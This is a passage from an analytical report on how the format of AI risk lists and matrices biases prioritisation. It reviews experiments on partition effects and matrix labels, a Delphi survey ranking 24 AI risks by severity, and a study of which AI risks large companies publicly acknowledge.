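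The effect favours whichever harms the list divides most finely, whether they are trivial or severe. NIST's list has one entry for weapons of mass destruction but four for kinds of output: confabulation, hateful content, disinformation and obscene content. Splitting the weapons entry into four would tend to increase the share of resources given to weapons. Grouping the risks would also affect the division, as it did for the charities. In the GovAI researchers' proposal to sort risks by the actor responsible, weapons are in the same group as copyright infringement, so a company that began by giving each group an equal share would then have to divide one share between them.

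### Doctors, managers and divisions of a company

A manager often has to pick one risk to deal with first instead of dividing a budget. A pull towards equal shares can't affect that choice, but the way the options are grouped still can. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein gave 299 people menus of six items, with three listed separately and three grouped on one line. People were 36 percentage points more likely to choose from a set when its items had separate lines. For instance, 85% chose an animal charity when the menu listed animal charities individually, compared with 53% when it grouped them. The researchers gave some participants what they had picked, so the choices had modest real stakes.

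Tannenbaum and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that separate lines draw more attention. If so, people choosing among unpleasant options should have avoided the items listed separately, but the researchers found no support for this. They found consistent support for the second explanation, that people take a separate line as a sign that others often choose the item. A manager reading an official risk list could easily make the same inference, and it would have some basis, because the working group gave each risk a heading for some reason. But it would be a mistake to treat the number of headings as an estimate of harm.

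The way options are grouped also affects trained professionals. Williams and colleagues recount an experiment in which primary-care providers read a patient's case and chose one treatment from a menu. They chose aggressive treatments more often when the menu listed those treatments individually than when it grouped them. The patients were hypothetical, but the providers were working within their own field, so this is better evidence about specialists than the wine study.

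The closest evidence about whole organizations comes from corporate finance. Companies with several businesses tend to move money from divisions that perform well to divisions that perform badly. Earlier researchers blamed conflicts of interest between headquarters and division managers. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, argue that the pattern reflects a more general tendency to allocate evenly. If they are right, this tendency persists in organizations with real budgets and experienced staff. The older explanation is hard to rule out, though, because managers lobby for their divisions. The owners of risks in a register may lobby too, so an even safety budget could result from either lobbying or the layout of the list.

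Categories can also affect the likelihoods people enter in a risk register. When people don't know how probable something is, they tend to start by giving each listed possibility an equal chance. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2025), Ding and Feldman repeated experiments on this effect from 2003. They found it in several of the original scenarios, but it was weaker and depended more on context than they had expected. FORRT's catalogue of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Even a weak effect could matter for AI, where experts have had to spread their probabilities over five levels of severity with little data.

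### What people understand from a matrix

Once an organization has chosen which risks to list, it can use a matrix to compare them. Sutherland and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,699 people in total, on how well members of the public use matrices to compare risks. The matrices used the British government's likelihood bands, whose boundaries increase fivefold at each step, so moving down one band can mean very different reductions in probability. Moving a risk from the 5–25% band to the 1–5% band might reduce its probability by 12 percentage points, while moving one from the 0.2–1% band to the lowest band reduces it by less than one point.

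The first experiment, described earlier, compared a paragraph of text with three grids: a standard one with rectangular cells, one with square cells, and a "logarithmic" one whose cells grow towards the top right. Participants answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two flood risks had the larger cut in likelihood. Average scores were poor in every format, at 7.60 for the standard grid, 7.20 for the square one, 7.75 for the logarithmic one and 7.21 for the text. Only the logarithmic grid did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small. Participants read the matrices well, averaging about 6.8 out of 8 on simple questions such as which risk was more likely. But they struggled to judge how much two risks differed, which is what someone setting priorities most needs to know.

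The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the numbers on the axes. Half the participants saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times the one before. They also put the explanation of the levels either in a separate key or directly on the axes (or, for the text, within the sentences). The table gives average scores out of 18.

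| Format | Labels 1–5, separate key | Labels 1–5, built in | Labels 1–625, separate key | Labels 1–625, built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard grid | 7.60 | 7.84 | 10.32 | 10.86 |
| Logarithmic grid | 7.40 | 8.36 | 10.10 | 11.05 |
| Text | 7.23 | 7.09 | 10.91 | 9.19 |

Changing the labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Sutherland and colleagues give the effect as *f* = 0.41 after adjusting for participants' skill with numbers. Part of the gain came from questions that asked how many times likelier one risk was than another, because the new labels made those answers easy to read off. Without those questions, the effect was *f* = 0.34. The new labels slightly lowered scores on the simplest questions, perhaps because participants weren't used to the labels.

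The grid itself contributed very little. A paragraph of text with the larger numbers and a separate key scored 10.91, well above either grid with labels from 1 to 5. Explaining the fivefold steps in a sentence didn't make up for leaving them out of the labels. A company that prints 1 to 5 on its matrix shouldn't rely on managers to remember the real scale from an appendix.

Geometric labels also have a mathematical advantage. If each step on both axes really is a fivefold increase, the labels are roughly proportional to the real quantities, so multiplying them gives a rough measure of expected loss, whereas multiplying labels of 1 to 5 misranks risks. Sutherland and colleagues warn that a number like 625 can make a vague assessment look precise, although they consider vague words the greater danger.

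These experiments are weaker evidence about people who use matrices at work. Participants in the first study received £1.40 and took a median of 23.5 minutes. In the second, only 359 of 1,260 participants had experience with risk matrices, and those 359 did comparatively well with the standard grid, probably because they already knew it. A company switching to new labels might see no benefit until its staff had practised. Staff probably wouldn't resist the change strongly, since 35% of participants preferred the geometric labels, 42% preferred 1 to 5, and the rest had no preference.

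### Reducing impact or reducing likelihood

Sutherland and colleagues also tested whether the shape of the matrix changes what people want to do about a risk. A local government could pay the same amount to move a flood risk down one level of likelihood or down one level of impact, and participants said which it should choose. In the first experiment, they chose impact about 54.5% of the time (an average score of 0.09, with impact scored as 1 and likelihood as −1).

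The preference for reducing impact was statistically clear but small, and it didn't depend on whether people had seen a standard grid, a square one, a logarithmic one or text. The second experiment also found this preference overall, and again the format didn't change it. So a better display can help people understand risks without changing which kind of reduction they value.

This result is no evidence that matrices make people neglect severity. But the question only let people choose between moving a single risk one step in likelihood and moving it one step in severity. It didn't ask them to choose between a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance, where multiplying the scores ranks the risks badly wrong.

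### Coloured cells

Many companies' matrices use colour to show priority, but the matrices in those experiments did not. *Which risk should I fix?*, by Sutherland and Protopopescu, summarizes later studies of coloured cells, in which people's decisions were biased towards moving a risk from one colour to another. The bias was most common among highly numerate people, who are the most likely to use risk matrices at work. The researchers recommend leaving colour out when a matrix is meant to inform rather than persuade.

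This could misdirect money. Suppose one measure cuts the chance of an event that would kill 2 million people from 30% to 10%, which prevents 400,000 expected deaths. Another cuts the chance of an event that would kill ten people from 3% to 0.5%, which prevents 0.25 expected deaths. Hardly anyone who saw those figures would choose the second measure. On a matrix, however, each measure looks like one step down, and the first risk stays red while the second goes from yellow to green.

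The poster *Which risk should I fix?* gives the direction of the bias but not its size, so nobody should build a policy on it alone. Cox proved that risks of equal size can get different colours, which matters if the bias is real. The finding about numerate people is a second reason, after the wine study, to doubt that skill protects against bad formats.

### Whether concern about one AI risk displaces another

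People who complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms assume that attention is limited, as do people who worry about unranked lists. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large the impact would be.

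As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if concern were zero-sum. The increase in the third experiment wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

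One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the same correction. Hoes and Gilardi measured this again with 4,800 people and found a small, statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction. Their conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction seems right.

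These experiments measured concern, though, not how people divide a budget. A participant can raise every rating at once, while a company that hires three more specialists in biological weapons has less money for bias testing. The results make it seem less likely that warning executives about catastrophe will stop them caring about discrimination, but they don't show what those executives would cut. Asking people to divide 100 points among the risks would have come closer to testing that.

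Another of their findings is more relevant to flat lists. Participants considered existential harms much less likely than immediate ones, but they rated the two about equally for impact if they happened, giving the end of humanity and harms such as biased decisions similar scores on a scale from 1 to 10. This range compression occurred in the ratings themselves, before any matrix grouped them into categories. A company might get much the same result if it asked untrained staff to fill in the severity column without defining its levels.

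### A trial with risk officers

None of these experiments asked people who manage AI risks to set priorities from an AI risk list, and none compared a ranked list with an unranked one. A fairly simple trial could do both. Researchers would recruit risk, security and compliance staff from organizations that build or buy AI systems, and give each person the same file on a fictional developer. The file would describe each risk's probability range, its likely harm and what each additional amount of spending would achieve. The researchers could then use the marginal rule to work out the best budget and compare each person's budget with it.

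The trial would vary three things at random:

- **Severity labels.** Half the participants get an alphabetical list, and half get the same list with each risk's worst plausible harm marked beside it.
- **Splitting.** The minor risks appear as one entry or as ten.
- **Scoring.** Participants use a five-by-five matrix with multiplied scores, or ranges of expected loss.

Combining these gives eight groups. The main outcomes would be the share of the budget that participants give to the most serious risk and the expected loss that remains. Participants should also choose the five risks they would report to the board.

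The researchers should test everyone's understanding before assigning participants to groups, as *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* did with an online sample. If the test came after participants had seen a format, excluding those who failed could remove more people from one group than another. Paying participants according to how much loss their budget prevents would give them a reason to think carefully.

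In the financial aid experiments, individual answers had a standard deviation of 16 to 21 percentage points in the group with more varied answers. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 340 people on each side of a comparison to have a 90% chance of detecting a five-point change in the gravest risk's share. Each of the three comparisons uses every participant, so about 680 people would be enough for all of them. That many risk officers could be hard to recruit, but detecting a ten-point change would require only about 170 people in total.

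Committees are harder to study because they may correct one member's mistake or settle on equal shares to avoid an argument, and a committee of five counts as one observation. A large company with many subsidiaries could run a field version by randomly assigning a template to each subsidiary and comparing their spending a year later. This would take much longer, but it would measure budgets instead of questionnaire answers.

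If splitting the minor risks moved money away from the gravest one, and severity labels reversed the shift, standards bodies could easily fix the problem by adding labels. If professionals produced nearly the same budgets in all eight groups, the format would be a poor explanation for badly set priorities, and reformers would do better to look at fines, customers and other pressures on companies.

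## How 272 experts ranked 24 AI risks

Members of the public in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave human extinction and biased decisions similar scores for impact, but they had no special knowledge of AI and no detailed severity scale. The 272 participants in the survey by Saeri and colleagues had both the knowledge and the scale, so their answers are a better test of whether people can distinguish AI risks by severity. An organization that wants to rank a list of AI risks is also likely to start with this survey, because few others have systematically compared AI risks with one another.

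### Three rounds of questions

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to whoever is most senior, and later rounds let anyone who misread a definition correct their answers. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

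To qualify, participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They came from 37 countries, though about 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine worked at companies developing the most advanced AI. Some volunteered through a public form, and the researchers acknowledge that these volunteers may worry more about AI than other experts.

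Participants rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so a different group rated each risk, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy.

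They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

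### The ranking

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
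| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through misuse, through goals that conflict with human ones, or by accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

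Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%.

Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity. AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer harm, also received low ratings. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the AI welfare ratings, because none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covers harm to AI systems.

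The researchers point out that the catastrophes are probably correlated, so it would be wrong to combine the 18 probabilities as if the risks were independent. Doing so would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030, but they didn't ask the experts about this combined chance.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the study, argues that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is hard to dispute for a catastrophe that kills a million people, and it is a good reason to spend much more on AI risk overall. But it doesn't help an organization decide where to start, because three-quarters of the 24 risks reach that 10% threshold.

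### What mitigations would change

An organization that follows the marginal rule gives more weight to how much mitigations would reduce a risk than to the risk's rank. Experts expected mitigations to reduce the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points, the same as for dangerous capabilities, although the chance from competitive dynamics was lower to begin with. They expected the chance from AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones to fall by 8 points, to 9%.

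These figures can't replace an estimate of what each measure would achieve, because a risk that starts at 21% can fall further than one that starts at 8%. Experts also gave similar reductions for every risk, with mean severity falling by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. One participant noticed that their answers had shifted by about 5 percentage points and wondered how much of this was a bias towards round numbers.

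### What a mean severity of 3.49 hides

According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, the researchers calculated mean severity by multiplying the number of each level by its probability and adding the products. For example, a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 has a mean of 2.55.

The mean severity, like the average rank in Vei and colleagues' method, treats every step as equal, even where a level covers a hundredfold range. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people and another is equally likely to kill nobody or 2 million. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the second has 20,000 times as many expected deaths.

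The top five risks show a milder version of this problem. Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05 in mean severity, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5% and 12.8%. The means are close because experts thought false information was more likely to do serious harm short of a catastrophe. Without catastrophes, false information averages 3.21 and dangerous capabilities 3.08. If each severity level stood for 100 times as much harm as the one below, the mean for dangerous capabilities would be over one and a half times the mean for false information, instead of about 1% higher.

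The gap of 8.7 percentage points between dangerous capabilities and false information probably isn't due to chance, because it is about 2.6 standard errors if the two panels are treated as independent. The gaps between dangerous capabilities and the other three risks in the table could easily be due to chance.

The top level covers much larger differences because it has no upper limit. Experts who gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe may mostly have been thinking of financial losses just over $100 billion, while some of those rating dangerous capabilities may have been thinking of human extinction. The survey didn't ask how bad a catastrophe would be, so its results are compatible with expected losses that differ a thousandfold. An organization therefore can't use them to divide a budget in proportion to harm.

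### Are the risks really similar in size?

The simplest explanation for the similar scores is that many AI risks really are about equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Some experts gave specific reasons for rating familiar risks highly. One argued that a single viral post with false trade figures could lead to tariffs worth trillions of dollars.

In another survey question, all 272 experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. The risk of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts chose it. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. This is some evidence that the experts didn't agree on a few standout risks, even when limited to three choices.

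However, disagreement can make risks look equal when nobody thinks they are. If half a group considers weapons the only serious risk and the other half says the same about power centralization, the two risks will get the same average rating. Another problem is that the severity ratings come from different panels. Specialists in environmental harm and specialists in weapons may have applied the same scale differently, and the researchers suspect that experts may be particularly worried about their own fields.

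### A broad definition of catastrophe

The definition of catastrophe could also have made the scores more similar. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest severity level that applied. A risk that could never kill a million people could therefore count as catastrophic because of its cost.

The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the one for deaths. In the economist Jones's figures, described earlier, preventing one death is worth about $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold.

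Some experts also added up losses over the whole five years, which lowers the threshold to $20 billion a year. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that, and another said the same of cyberattacks. A third called the question "severely flawed" because a year of unemployment for a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole was flourishing.

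Overlap between the risks could have had a similar effect. If a company rushed out a model under weak regulation and a terrorist used it to make a pathogen, the resulting pandemic could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms.

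Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on financial harm because it is easy to quantify, that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line. This explanation has the most direct support of those possible, because experts' comments show some of them reasoning this way. But the researchers published only a few comments on each risk, so it isn't clear how many did. Asking about deaths and financial losses separately would show how much the definition matters.

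### A pull towards an even spread

Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly over the options offered, could also have made the scores similar. An even spread over the five levels would put 20% on each, including catastrophe. This is only a hypothesis, because the researchers gave everyone the same five levels and couldn't test whether the number of levels affected the answers.

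The experts didn't just split their points evenly, since that would have given every risk a mean of 3.0 and the top five are all well above it. But even a partial pull towards an even split could greatly shrink the differences between risks. Suppose experts believe that one risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 0.1% chance, but their answer for the second moves a quarter of the way towards the first. They would then answer 20% and about 5.1%, and a 200-fold difference would shrink to about fourfold. That is roughly the ratio between the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and the 5% that every risk exceeded.

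Round numbers could have a similar effect. Several of the published comments mention probabilities such as 5%, 10% and 30%. Someone who thinks in steps of five percentage points would have to put a one-in-a-thousand chance down as zero.

Comparing surveys with different answer formats doesn't settle the question. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers entered their own estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, choosing from ranges such as 40% to 60%, gave a mean of 50.5% before the event. The paper lists the ranges as one possible reason for the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced considerably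 between the two surveys.

The median in the 2023 survey was 5%, less than a third of the mean, because a minority gave very high answers. A minority could have raised the Delphi results in the same way, since they are also means. If a tenth of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and everyone else put it at zero, the mean would be 5%. The researchers report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is.

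A better test would give a randomly chosen half of the experts a scale that divides catastrophe into three levels, such as 1 million to 10 million deaths, 10 million to 1 billion, and more than 1 billion. If this group gave more total probability to catastrophe than the other half, the layout of the scale would partly explain the high figures. The extra levels would also show which risks experts associate with the worst outcomes.

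### Severity compared with concern

The risks that concerned experts most were not always those with the highest severity ratings. Overreliance ranked eighth for concern and 20th for severity. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the top five risks for severity, but large-scale disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality replaced them in the top five for concern.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside experts' own fields may stand out to them, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second explanation fits overreliance well. One expert described it as a gradual loss of human judgement that is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. None of the scale's ten kinds of harm directly covers emotional dependence or a decline in people's ability to think for themselves, and much of the damage might come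 after 2030.

Three risks rank high on every measure: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralization. All three are in the top five for both severity and concern, and the experts gave each a more than 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. This agreement is better evidence for prioritizing them than their exact position in either ranking.

### Comparison with other forecasts

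Most other surveys and forecasts treat AI as a single source of risk, so they can help check whether the Delphi probabilities are generally too high or too low, but not whether the risks are ranked in the right order.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, while their own experts gave each of the 24 risks more than 5%. But in one tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, which is 800 times the threshold in the Delphi study, where financial losses alone can also qualify as catastrophic. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the definitions rather than real disagreement.

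The researchers also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. The question they cite, from Metaculus, is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. Since 1,000 deaths is a thousandth of the Delphi threshold, this agreement is weak evidence about the chance of a disaster that kills a million people.

People with a record of accurate forecasting tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than specialists do. The researchers chose specialists because comparing 24 technical risks requires detailed knowledge, and they accept that the probabilities may be less accurate. An organization could reasonably trust the experts' reasons for concern more than the 10% figure.

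### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts separated the risks more clearly when they considered particular industries. They rated finance as highly vulnerable to fraud, security vulnerabilities in AI systems and AI system failures. For health care, they gave high ratings to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. A hospital that followed the overall severity ranking would put overreliance near the bottom of its list, even though a doctor who trusts an AI system's wrong diagnosis could kill a patient.

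For nearly every risk, the experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing it to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated members of the public and others affected by AI among the most vulnerable but assigned them much less responsibility.

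## Which AI risks large companies acknowledge

Outsiders can't read companies' risk registers, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, used public documents such as annual reports and AI policies to find out which AI risks 200 of the world's largest companies acknowledge. The study uses the same 24 risks as the group's survey of 272 experts, so readers can compare the risks companies mention with those the experts fear. An *acknowledgement* is a public statement in which a company recognizes that a given AI risk exists or is relevant, even if it doesn't describe doing anything about it.

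### A sample of 200 companies

The sample consists of the 100 largest companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 chosen at random from ranks 101 to 1,000. In the estimates for the top 1,000, each randomly chosen company counts nine times, so the estimates for rare risks are rough. The 0.9% figure for competitive dynamics, for example, comes from one company, Wolters Kluwer, which warned that some vendors might cut corners to stay competitive.

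The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model labelled passages about AI risks, and a human reviewer made the final decision on every risk for every company. These decisions involve a lot of judgement, and when two people independently labelled the same passages with specific risks, their agreement was only 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical labels. If two or three more companies acknowledge one risk than another, the difference therefore means little, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a difference of thirty companies.

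Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%. The top 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks each, or about 4.3 among the companies that acknowledged any.

The table shows the five risks that the top 100 acknowledged most, followed by five others for comparison. The second column gives the experts' estimate of the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. The last column covers the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI.

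| Risk | Chance of severe or catastrophic harm | Top 100 companies | Top 1,000 (estimate) | General-purpose AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 39.4% | 41% | 18.5% | 11 of 13 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50.0% | 35% | 16.1% | 8 of 13 |
| Fraud and scams | 35.8% | 29% | 11.0% | 6 of 13 |
| Loss of privacy | 44.0% | 26% | 11.6% | 9 of 13 |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 37.3% | 25% | 10.6% | 9 of 13 |
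| False information | 51.9% | 16% | 8.8% | 6 of 13 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 53.9% | 4% | 0.4% | 4 of 13 |
| AI misalignment | 39.3% | 2% | 0.2% | 2 of 13 |
| Competitive dynamics | 53.4% | 0% | 0.9% | 0 of 13 |
| Power centralization | 49.6% | 0% | 0.0% | 0 of 13 |

### Is attention spread evenly?

The top 100 companies made 292 acknowledgements, counting each company once per risk. An even spread would give each of the 24 risks about 12, but discrimination got 41 and ten risks got four or fewer each. The five most acknowledged risks account for 53% of the total, and the ten least acknowledged account for 6%. Under an even spread, those shares would be 21% and 42%.

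So companies give more attention to some risks than to others, at least as measured by public acknowledgement. Their attention may be even more concentrated than these numbers show, because a company that mentions a risk in one sentence counts the same as one that devotes a whole policy to it.

The search method could have exaggerated the bunching a little. The researchers searched company websites for "AI" together with general words such as "governance" and "policy", but the search terms also included "bias" and "security", which made documents about discrimination and cyberattacks easier to find. The effect is probably small, because the researchers read every company's annual report anyway and searched the documents for terms related to all 24 risks.

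Companies also acknowledge some risks much more often than others that have equal standing on NIST's list of twelve. Harmful bias, data privacy, confabulation and hateful or obscene content are separate items on that list, but of the top 100 companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination, 26 loss of privacy, 16 false information and 9 toxic content. If most of these companies had worked through NIST's list item by item and reported the results, the numbers would probably be much closer together.

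### Is attention the reverse of severity?

The rank correlation between the experts' severity estimates and the number of companies acknowledging each risk is −0.16, on a scale from −1 (companies acknowledge the gravest risks least) to 1 (they acknowledge them most). The 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data show no clear relationship. When the experts assume practical efforts to reduce the risks, the correlation is −0.26, which is also compatible with zero.

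The experts' estimates range only from 29% for toxic content to 54% for dangerous capabilities. If the actual differences in severity are much larger than these estimates suggest, the true correlation could be more strongly positive or more strongly negative.

The five risks that the experts considered gravest received 55 acknowledgements, or 19% of the total, almost exactly what an even spread across all the risks would give them. The five least grave received 39, or 13%, so companies don't simply favour trivial risks over serious ones. But the acknowledgements of the gravest five were concentrated in two of them. Weapons and cyberattacks received 35 and false information 16, while dangerous capabilities received four, and competitive dynamics and power centralization received none.

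### Harm to the company and harm to other people

The 35% for weapons and cyberattacks may include many companies that did not have a very grave danger in mind, because the category covers everything from malware to biological weapons. All four of the sample statements that Saeri and colleagues publish for it concern cyberattacks. Google and Microsoft describe how their own models might help attackers, while T-Mobile US and PepsiCo expect criminals to use AI against them. A company worried about better malware therefore counts the same as a developer worried that its model could help someone disable critical infrastructure. None of the 11 chemical and pharmaceutical companies in the top 100 acknowledged the category, although chemical and biological weapons are closer to their line of work than to most others.

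The category "devaluation of human creativity" also mixes harm to other people with risks to the companies themselves. The trading company Itochu warned that AI imitations of performers' voices cost the performers money and damage trust in them. Disney, Apple, L'Oréal and Qualcomm wrote about copyright, including whether they could protect their own work and whether others might accuse them of infringement. Under "loss of privacy", the investment firm Blackstone warned that confidential information entered into an AI tool could become accessible to its competitors.

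These statements are examples rather than a random sample, so they can't show what share of acknowledgements concern the company itself. But they fit earlier research cited in the study, which found that when companies choose what to report, they favour risks to their own finances and neglect harms to markets, institutions and the public. A company that lists "weapons and cyberattacks" may not have considered mass casualties.

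A company may contribute to competitive dynamics and power centralization, while most of the harm falls on others. A developer's lawyers are unlikely to encourage it to write in an annual report that competition tempts it to release unsafe products, since anyone who later sued the developer could quote the sentence in court. This is a plausible reason for the zeros in the table, even if the developer's executives discuss the problem regularly.

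### Exposed industries and responsible developers

Companies are more likely to acknowledge risks that threaten their own industry. The surveyed experts rated each industry's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. Among the top 100, companies were 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point of vulnerability, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 10.8. In industries that the experts considered extremely vulnerable to the devaluation of human creativity, 67% of companies acknowledged that risk, compared with 17% in moderately vulnerable ones.

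Part of this association could arise because technology and media companies write more about AI in general. Experts rated their sector extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and its companies acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks, compared with 0.6 for a group that includes mining, construction and most manufacturing. But the association also holds within finance. On average, about 15% of financial companies acknowledged a risk to which experts rated their sector extremely vulnerable, compared with about 5% for a risk to which it was rated highly vulnerable.

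Even so, across all industries, companies did not acknowledge 77% of the risks to which experts judged their industry extremely vulnerable. Finance received this rating for both fraud and security vulnerabilities in AI systems, but of the 21 financial companies in the top 100, 11 acknowledged fraud and only two acknowledged the security vulnerabilities.

Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between how responsible a company is for addressing a risk and how likely it is to acknowledge that risk. Developers of general-purpose AI are a weak test of this because the experts rated their responsibility between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5 for every risk. Providers of AI infrastructure, such as chipmakers and cloud companies, are a better test because their scores range from 2.4 to 4.8. For these providers, the rank correlation between responsibility and acknowledgment, calculated from the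 published figures, is about 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few risks. They acknowledged discrimination, for which their responsibility score is 2.4, slightly more often than environmental harm, for which it is 4.8.

The gap between discrimination and misalignment among developers is much clearer. Eleven of the 13 developers (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged *misalignment*, in which an AI system acts in conflict with human goals or values. Neither severity nor responsibility explains this gap, because the experts gave both risks about a 39% chance of severe or catastrophic harm and held developers slightly more responsible for misalignment.

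However, the 15% doesn't describe the companies best known for building advanced AI. Developing general-purpose AI is the main AI role of only three of the 13: Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. The others include Apple, Samsung and China Mobile. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because the sample contains only companies publicly listed in December 2025. The researchers also excluded model cards, which describe individual AI models and are a natural place for a developer to discuss misalignment. But they included some developers' safety frameworks, and one of the two acknowledgements comes from Google's.

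### Annual filings in the United States

Most listed American companies must describe their main risks in an annual filing called Form 10-K. According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, the share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that flagged AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by August 2025. Vien (2025), in *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a ‘material risk’*, gives the 2024 share as 58%. The Conference Board's April 2026 update puts the share at 83% by December 2025.

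In the August 2025 count, 38% of companies cited reputational risk, more than any other kind. Typical worries were AI projects that fail to deliver and customer-facing tools that make embarrassing mistakes. Cybersecurity was second at 20%. Fewer companies discussed changing regulation, intellectual property and privacy.

Reputational damage isn't comparable to the risks on the MIT list, because it happens to a company as a result of some other failure. A biased hiring tool, a leak of customer records and a fatal malfunction could all come under this heading. The count therefore can't show how companies rank these harms, or whether they are concerned about a serious accident or a rude chatbot.

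The different definitions also help explain why 83% of one group of large companies report AI as a risk while an estimated 62% of another group acknowledge none of the 24 risks. A company that warns investors about the cost of adopting AI counts as reporting AI risk in the filings data, but it may not have acknowledged any of the 24. The filings data also cover only US-listed companies, which have a legal duty to report.

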